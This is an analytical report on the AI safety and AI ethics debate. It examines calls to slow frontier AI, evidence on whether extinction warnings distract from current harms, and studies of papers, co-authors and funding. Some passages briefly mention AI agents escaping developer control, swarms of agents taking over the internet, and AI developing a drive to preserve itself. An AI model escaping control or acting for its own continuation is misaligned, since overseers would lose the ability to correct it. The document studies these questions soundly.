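Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reached a similar judgement in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an international report published in November for the World Internet Conference. They wrote that criminal misuse, damage to information and failures in critical systems are already doing harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. They also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.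 The public record is therefore likely to be incomplete and probably over-represents companies and institutes that chose to disclose their failures.

### Slowing down or building resilience

In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress. It asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Laboratory employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Critics tend to treat such appeals as marketing or as an attempt to capture regulators.

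Narayanan and Kapoor think the people who issue these warnings are sincere but mistaken. They argue that AI amplifies existing dangers and that the problem is how little governments spend on protection from them. Their main example is pandemics. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation since the 2009 influenza pandemic, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. They argue that cybersecurity is in a worse position because few specialists study how one failure could spread through much of the internet. They take seriously Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet, but find his wording somewhat exaggerated.

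Employees' sincerity is weak evidence that they are right. They can know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model behaves or how often a safeguard fails, and OpenAI's disclosures this summer were bad enough to make that knowledge valuable. But whether such failures would lead to extinction also depends on armies, hospitals, power grids and governments, and AI engineers have no special knowledge of these.

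The British advice after the Zero Energy test supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position on cybersecurity. Haigh told organisations to take unneeded services off the internet, fix flaws within hours, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack. He acknowledged none of this was new and said the necessary tools already existed. An organisation that followed the advice would be safer from criminals, with or without AI tools, and from an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control.

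The expectation in *AI as Normal Technology* that there will be time to adapt is more open to question. The paper observes that in high-stakes work such as predicting reoffending, most organisations still use decades-old statistical methods, largely because safety concerns slow the adoption of complex models. Criminals have no such reason to wait. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's own institutions, linked recent attacks to ARTEX, a tool whose original source was taken down in October after reports of misuse, although copies remained available. Attackers may start using a new tool within months of its invention.

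A slowdown and spending on resilience can also support each other. OpenAI used its two-week pause to improve isolation and monitoring, and a hospital could use a six-month delay to replace old software. A pause in which nobody improved anything would mainly postpone the danger. Calls for a slower pace are therefore most persuasive when they specify what companies and governments should do with the extra time.

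### Acting before the evidence is clear

In July 2026 a scientific panel appointed by the United Nations described the evidence dilemma behind all of these arguments. Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may lose the chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

On AISI's figures, if the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold in two years. If a legislature started work on a law when models could complete one-hour tasks and passed it two years later, the law would apply to models that could complete tasks of more than 30 hours. The Zero Energy test was out of date even sooner. AISI spent five months building it, and OpenAI's model passed it on first use.

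Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but scientists cannot give that guarantee for many other technologies either, and a government that required it would have to ban many of them. The dilemma is a reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it does not establish how much evidence is enough. Without some minimum, anyone could use it to justify banning anything.

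Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend different responses for different kinds of harm. Where harm is frequent and spreads quickly, they want prompt containment. Where it builds up slowly, as in employment or education, governments can monitor it and adjust. Where it would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and have a way to shut the system down. Deciding beforehand which result will trigger a pause makes developers less tempted to reinterpret a bad result once a product is ready for sale.

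The temptation remains if the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and profits from the release. Outside testers can help, but AISI's failed prediction suggests they should start developing the next test before a model passes the current one.

Waiting for evidence has drawbacks in discrimination cases too, as Derek Mobley's unresolved lawsuit shows. But if he wins, he can still receive compensation and Workday can change the program. After a catastrophe that killed millions of people, a court could not give the victims a remedy, even if it established who was responsible.

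## Experiments and surveys: whether warnings of catastrophe distract from current harms

The distraction claim is that current harms would have received more attention, money or regulation if fewer people had warned of catastrophe. For this to be true, the warnings must use up something limited, such as a newspaper's pages or a parliament's time, and at least part of it would otherwise have to have gone to current AI harms rather than to unrelated subjects.

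A fall in the share of AI coverage devoted to current harms isn't enough to establish that warnings of catastrophe distract from those harms. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI a month, 60 of them about current harms. If the editors add 20 stories about extinction and cut 20 about football, the share falls to 50%, but the paper still runs 60 stories about current harms. If they cut 20 stories about biased software instead, the share falls to 40% and the paper runs only 40.

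Critics also make the claim about different groups of people, and evidence about one group may tell us little about another.

| Version | What is limited | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | A person's concern | People worry less about current harms after reading about catastrophe |
| Media and donors | Pages, airtime and grants | Current harms get fewer stories or less money than they otherwise would have |
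| Governments | Legislative time, staff and political will | Officials drop, delay or weaken action on current harms to deal with catastrophe |

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract the public from pressing current issues. One of them remarked that such stories are very easy to talk about. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* called for the whole public conversation to turn from a future doomsday to present risks, and *Big bang, low bar* replied to them. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That commentary adds the global justice objection that neither focus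 captures what AI does to poorer countries.

### The argument, premise by premise

Most people who make the distraction claim do so in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the reasoning from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

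- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that may exist in the future.

Another premise is that if talk of catastrophe has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

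Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw anything away from current harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Companies also have their own reasons to deal with current failures. Google, for example, took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

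Swoboda and colleagues judge the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from current harms to be largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from a dataset may do nothing to keep an advanced system under control, so a developer might have to choose between reducing bias and improving control.

Their reply is convincing on investment, where ChatGPT is an obvious common cause, but less convincing on politicians. The deepfake bills show that leaders don't ignore current harms altogether. A more careful critic, however, claims only that leaders do less than they otherwise would have. We can't test that claim by listing what a governor signed, because nobody knows what he would have signed without the debate about catastrophe.

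### Three experiments on individuals

The individual version of the distraction claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can decide who reads what. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

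Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

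Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a problem. "Likelihood" was the chance that it would happen within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact in May, after realising that the capability question might mix up the two.

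The existential headlines made people more afraid of existential risk, raising its capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The distraction claim depends on whether the same headlines lowered ratings of immediate risks relative to the control group.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
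| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The corrected values matter more here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

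Only one estimate in the table is negative, the direction that distraction would produce. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. A critic could fairly cite this as the effect they had predicted, but it did not recur in June. The published p-value for June implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, though a very small one is possible.

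The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. Hoes put it more accurately in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments to show that warnings of extinction clearly increase concern about immediate harms, but only the February result supports that after correction.

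In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. So people who read about extinction still seemed to worry about other harms, which is good evidence against the individual version of the claim.

The experiment can't settle the other versions of the distraction claim, mainly because participants never had to choose between risks. They rated each one separately and could give every risk a ten, whereas an editor with one free page or a minister with time for one bill has to leave something out. The experiment also compared them with people who read no headlines, but in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about bias. Comparing readers of existential headlines with readers of headlines about immediate harms would come closer to that situation.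 Five headlines are also few compared with the years of coverage that everyone, including the control group, had already been exposed to.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, sign a petition for responsible AI development or state their support for AI policies. Those measures are closer to politics, but the article concentrates on the three ratings.

### Searches, followers and grants

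Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on the media and donors from a check that Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the preparedness camp than to its critics.

The check compared the months before and after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher afterwards, and critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps. Their organisations didn't seem to lose funding either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

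Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of general excitement about AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

This evidence is weak, as Grunewald admitted. ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general, so searches for bias could have risen even if warnings of catastrophe held them back. The statistical model corrects for this only if no other hidden cause affected both kinds of search. The grants came from just two foundations, which can take months to decide on an application, and the data end within a year of the pause letter. Still, the evidence makes an immediate collapse in support for the fairness agenda implausible.

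Search data from the next two years suggest that the warnings drew little public interest in the first place. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

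But data on what readers search for doesn't show what editors choose to cover. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often dealt with existential themes, but how often a theme appears doesn't show which stories it replaced. To find that out, researchers would have to count stories about bias in the same newspapers before and after a major warning, and compare the change with coverage of a subject that the warning shouldn't affect.

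### Which risks researchers put first

If warnings of catastrophe crowded out other concerns, one might expect to see it among AI researchers, who hear them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 of these researchers, conducted in June and July 2024. Respondents described in their own words the single thing that worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

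O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers. But bias came up hardly more often than existential risk, in 4.5% of answers, and the ranking depends on how one groups the answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together account for at most 12% of answers, and bias, privacy and inequality for at most 12.3%, so only a minority of answers raised either agenda's central concerns. These totals are maximums because an answer could count under as many as three headings.

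Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment more often than those who didn't (5% against 1%). They also mentioned privacy more often (5% against 2%), though we would expect them to mention it less if concern about catastrophe distracted from current harms. However, people who expect AGI may differ in other ways too. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias.

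The sample was large but may not be representative. About 7.6% of the authors invited began the survey, and about 4% of those invited gave usable responses.

Researchers sound more alarmed when asked for a probability. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, half the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions adopted the doomers' perspective. His criticism is reasonable, but the two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading.

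Catastrophic risks ranked higher in a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Each expert picked three top concerns from 24 risks. They most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of them), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

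The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took additional measures. That figure depends on the definition of catastrophe, which for Saeri and colleagues included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Earlier forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. Under the lower threshold, inequality and unemployment, a typical concern of the fairness agenda, qualified as a catastrophic risk and stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

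The two studies used different questions and different respondents, so they don't show that researchers became more afraid between 2024 and 2025, though they may have. A list reminds respondents of risks they wouldn't have thought of, and someone with three choices can name both a current harm and a future one.

### The disagreement underneath

Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on existential risk in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth held both opinions.

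The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some experts regard AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off one that misbehaves. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether they agreed that people can always turn AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

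The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. The link may also arise because people who are already worried read more about safety. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and the sample included roughly ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme.

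This disagreement explains why data on distraction change few minds. People who are sure that humans can always shut an AI system down will think time spent on loss of control is wasted, even if it takes no attention away from current harms, while those who think extinction quite likely will accept some distraction to help prevent it. Grunewald concluded that the two camps would do better to argue about the size of the risks, since agreeing on that would resolve most of their dispute about distraction.

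### What worries and moves the public

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a concern. When asked only about AI, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, as Trippenbach and colleagues report. In various polls, about 60% of respondents also say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

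Poll respondents can easily agree that a risk should be a priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters told YouGov that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet when the British public and AI researchers each chose AI's negative effects from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Neither discrimination nor extinction was in the top three. All of these polls predate the Hugging Face breach and this autumn's attacks on governments, which may have changed people's priorities.

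Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

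The team has an interest in the result, because its members want to mobilise the public behind stricter rules on AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they regard extinction as a real danger. They propose that campaigners talk about jobs and children, because public pressure on those subjects would create demand for regulation that also reduces catastrophic risk. They would thus use concern about current harms to serve the preparedness agenda, which reverses the usual accusation. However, a government could respond to such a campaign with rules on chatbots for children and do nothing about frontier models.

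The test supports the fairness agenda less than the phrase "nearer harms" suggests. It had no separate theme for discrimination, and the closest theme, inequality, did poorly. Each theme had three messages, so one badly worded message could pull down the average, as happened with mental health. Respondents also reported only what they found compelling, not what they would act on. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own employment with political action.

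Warnings of extinction may be more persuasive in person, but the evidence is thin. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Soares gave the talk and wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no control group. The researchers did not ask about current harms, so the result does not show whether such warnings distract from them.

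### How to test the government version

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, once made the distraction argument but has since withdrawn it. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he distinguished the opinions of individuals from the work of advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had not borne out the argument in either case. Since President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, he said, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other, even though they were unwilling to work together. The essay itself argues that AI ethics has instead hurt AI safety, because officials who dislike AI ethics have become hostile to the word "safety" as well. Both views are judgements by close observers and are not based on measurement.

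A field experiment could test whether warnings of catastrophe distract legislators from current harms. Researchers would randomly assign legislators' offices to receive a briefing on catastrophic risk, a briefing on discrimination, both, or a briefing on an unrelated subject. Each office would then divide a fixed number of hearing days among several AI problems, a choice that Hoes and Gilardi's participants never faced. Over the next two years, the researchers would record each office's bills, amendments, questions and votes. If offices briefed only on catastrophe did less about discrimination than those briefed on the unrelated subject, the warnings would have distracted them. Including offices that received both briefings would show whether also hearing about discrimination prevents this.

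The experiment would have to be large. If 15% of offices would normally sponsor a bill on discrimination, reliably detecting a fall to 10% would take nearly 700 offices in each of the four groups, so the researchers would need to recruit from many legislatures. Legislators also talk to one another, which would make differences between the groups harder to detect.

A briefing is a milder stimulus than a national alarm, so researchers should also study real alarms, such as the Hugging Face breach, whose date no legislature chose. Some legislatures were already considering a bill on automated decisions in July 2026. Researchers could compare those that then took up a bill on frontier models with those that did not, tracking how much committee time the older bill received, which amendments it lost and whether it passed. Legislatures that respond to an alarm may differ from the rest in other ways,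 so the comparison is credible only if similar bills had progressed at a similar pace in both groups before July.

The researchers should count enforcement as well as statutes, because a government can leave its discrimination law unchanged but move inspectors from enforcing it to testing AI models.

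## Counts of papers, co-authors and grants

Researchers' time and donors' money are also limited, and both are easier to measure than legislators' attention. Three recent studies counted the papers and co-authors in the academic fields closest to the two agendas, usually called AI ethics and AI safety. The largest donors publish at least some of their grants.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. In a trial, this keyword filter had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they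 then used a language model to check titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as safety if it had only safety terms, as ethics if it had only ethics terms, and as mixed if it had both. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. For the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% were within one field.

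In a hypothetical network of six people that illustrates the measure, three safety researchers have all written with one another, and so have three ethics researchers, which makes six links. If one of the ethics researchers then writes a safety paper with one of the safety researchers, six of the seven links, or 86%, stay within a field. Each field's own figure is lower, at 75%, because the link between the fields counts against both. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher are with another safety researcher, and the same is true for ethics. In the real network, the field figures were 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

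But Eva has now published in both fields, so her own label is "mixed", and the result depends on what one does with her.

| Treatment of Eva | Links within one field |
|---|---|
| Assign her to ethics, her main field | 6 of 7 = 86% |
| Put her in a third, mixed group | 4 of 7 = 57% |
| Remove her and her links | 4 of 4 = 100% |

In the real network 2,328 authors, or 51%, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" and don't explain how they treated everyone else. They can't have removed the mixed authors, because the figure would then have been 100%. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so an author with only safety papers can't have a co-author with only ethics papers.

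A third group doesn't fit the published figures either. If 73.5% of safety's links and 68.2% of ethics' links are internal, there are 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every link between the fields. Together, that is 4.92 internal links for every link between the fields, or 83.1% of the total, which leaves no links to a mixed group. So Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one field or the other, presumably the one whose terms that author used more.

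The 83.1% therefore measures how often people write with others who lean the same way, and about half of those people have used the vocabulary of both fields. Some of them probably did so only by accident. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single paper on explaining credit decisions could be enough to count someone as using both.

If authors had ignored field when choosing co-authors, about 51% of links would still have joined people in the same field, because the two fields are similar in size. The actual share is well above that, but the method produces part of the difference, since co-authors get some of their labels from the paper that links them. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which can't correct for this.

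Their other measures suggest a milder separation. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so ethics researchers are slightly nearer to the safety field than to one another. At seven links, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

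In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also attribute more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers. The matching figure in their results is for authors, the best-connected 5% of whom lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When the field labels were shuffled, they still lay on 86.4%. A few prolific people lie on most of the shortest routes in this network however its members are labelled, so the figure is weak evidence that contact between these two fields is especially fragile.

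### What the two fields publish

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years and had language models classify each title and abstract as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. In a second pass, they dropped papers in which ethics or safety was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics and 2,182 safety papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
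|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |
| Papers naming Black communities | 7 | 24 |

Safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Little of this growth was research on catastrophe itself. Three topics make up 72% of safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling or detecting deceptive systems, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. So even if safety papers displaced ethics papers, warnings of extinction would not necessarily be the reason. Companies also need chatbots that refuse harmful requests, and that alone could explain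 much of the demand for safety research.

Safety and ethics papers also use different evidence. Automated metrics, or scores calculated by a program, appear in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers report studies of people, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers, and fewer than 1% draw on systems in use, compared with about 5%. The audits of hiring and health-care software showed that many discriminatory effects show up only in studies of people or of systems in use, so a researcher who works only with benchmarks can easily miss them.

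Only 11% of safety abstracts include even one sentence about harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety figure hardly changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold. But Silva and Oduro did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk, so an abstract whose only stated purpose was to prevent a global catastrophe would not have counted as mentioning harm to people. The 11% is a fair measure of how rarely safety researchers write about particular people and present injuries, but it doesn't show that the researchers are indifferent to human welfare.

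### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Six of those mention it only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black communities.

Silva and Oduro explain this with the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter. She argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were humanity itself, and defines him by contrast with people it ranks below him. Defenders of slavery and colonial rule used that ranking to justify them. Applied to AI, the argument is that people who try to protect "humanity" also decide, often without noticing, whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Silva and Oduro hold that anti-Black racism has catastrophic effects, so a field that leaves it out can't be using severity to separate catastrophe from bias.

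Silva and Oduro find the same division in AI companies' safety frameworks. These set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have none for a model that performs much worse for Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. The two exceptions they name are the chipmaker Nvidia, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere.

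Their most persuasive evidence concerns safety measures that cause racial harm. Several papers found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech detectors or alignment training disadvantage racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present this as a matter of ethics, though it could also be called a safety failure. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race describe the racial harm in safety terms.

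It is harder to tell from the counts why safety papers mention race less often. About 10% of ethics papers mention it, roughly 28 times the share of safety papers. Much of that gap exists because most safety papers don't discuss harm to people at all. Among the papers that do, roughly 13% of ethics papers and 3% of safety papers mention race. Wynter's theory could explain the remaining fourfold difference, but so could a division of labour in which people who study racial harm prefer to publish where reviewers know the subject. More than half of the papers focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of the whole collection.

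The definition of safety also affects the result. Silva and Oduro classified research on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They acknowledge that race research counts as "ethics" partly because of this rule, and they offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. One of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, isn't independent, because Silva and Oduro would already have classified most papers on racial bias as ethics. The vocabulary check is better because it is based on how an abstract describes racial harm, regardless of its label.

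Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly to match the definition that triggers action inside companies. Roytburg and Miller used a much broader definition that includes the robustness and explainability of ordinary systems. Among papers in both collections, Silva and Oduro classed as safety only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller put there, and moved most of the rest to reliability or general machine learning. For ethics, the agreement was 81%. So the safety field that grew so fast in one study is largely different from the one whose co-authors were mapped in the other.

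In 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose research Silva and Oduro draw on, described AI safety as an "epistemic community". Its members work on different problems, such as alignment, evaluation and governance, but share methods, a commitment to reducing long-term and catastrophic risk, and overlapping sources of funding. Much of the community grew up outside universities, with its own terminology and key texts. This resembles Fleck's "thought style", which Böhnert applied to climate experts. Ahmed and colleagues also observed that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. A community with shared beliefs and funders could leave racial harm out of its research without anyone deciding to exclude it.

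### How each side writes about the other

Conference proceedings miss part of safety researchers' work because they often publish it as preprints and blog posts. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to a collection of published safety papers, for a total of 1,780 papers. They compared these with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences.

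OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, read nearly all of the papers in full and scored each from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

| Type | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
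| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control are based on abilities that deployed AI systems often lack. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing the other field's positions.

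Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A researcher writing a proof about fairness measures has little reason to discuss runaway AI. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Academics in the two fields mostly ignore each other, and the quarrel that began in public in 2023 has left few traces in their papers. It may be more active on social media and in online forums, which the study did not cover.

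The small categories are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first checked the scores by hand, agreement was only moderate for engagement and weaker for integration. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the second result is not an independent check. They also checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 disengaged papers. Even if all of those were classified correctly, up to about 3% of the group, or about 100 papers, could belong in the other three categories, which together contain only 163.

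Papers that engage with the other field most often do so on questions of values. About a third of the bridging and confrontation papers discuss moral reasoning or how to train a model on human preferences, compared with a tenth of disengaged papers. Bridging papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a chatbot should follow, while confrontation papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into one target. None of the bridging or confrontation papers covers making models robust against attack, a subject of 20% of disengaged papers.

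Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint research where one field's solution can cause a problem that the other field studies. They give the example of methods for reducing toxic speech that also bias a model against marginalised groups. Silva and Oduro found the same kind of failure under the heading of ethics. To study it properly, a team needs both the technical skill to rebuild the filter and knowledge of whose speech it blocks.

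Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis, although they think it may be one of the main causes of confrontation.

### What donors give

The best figures on the preparedness side come from Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

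On the other side, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, has made the most visible commitment. The coalition promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

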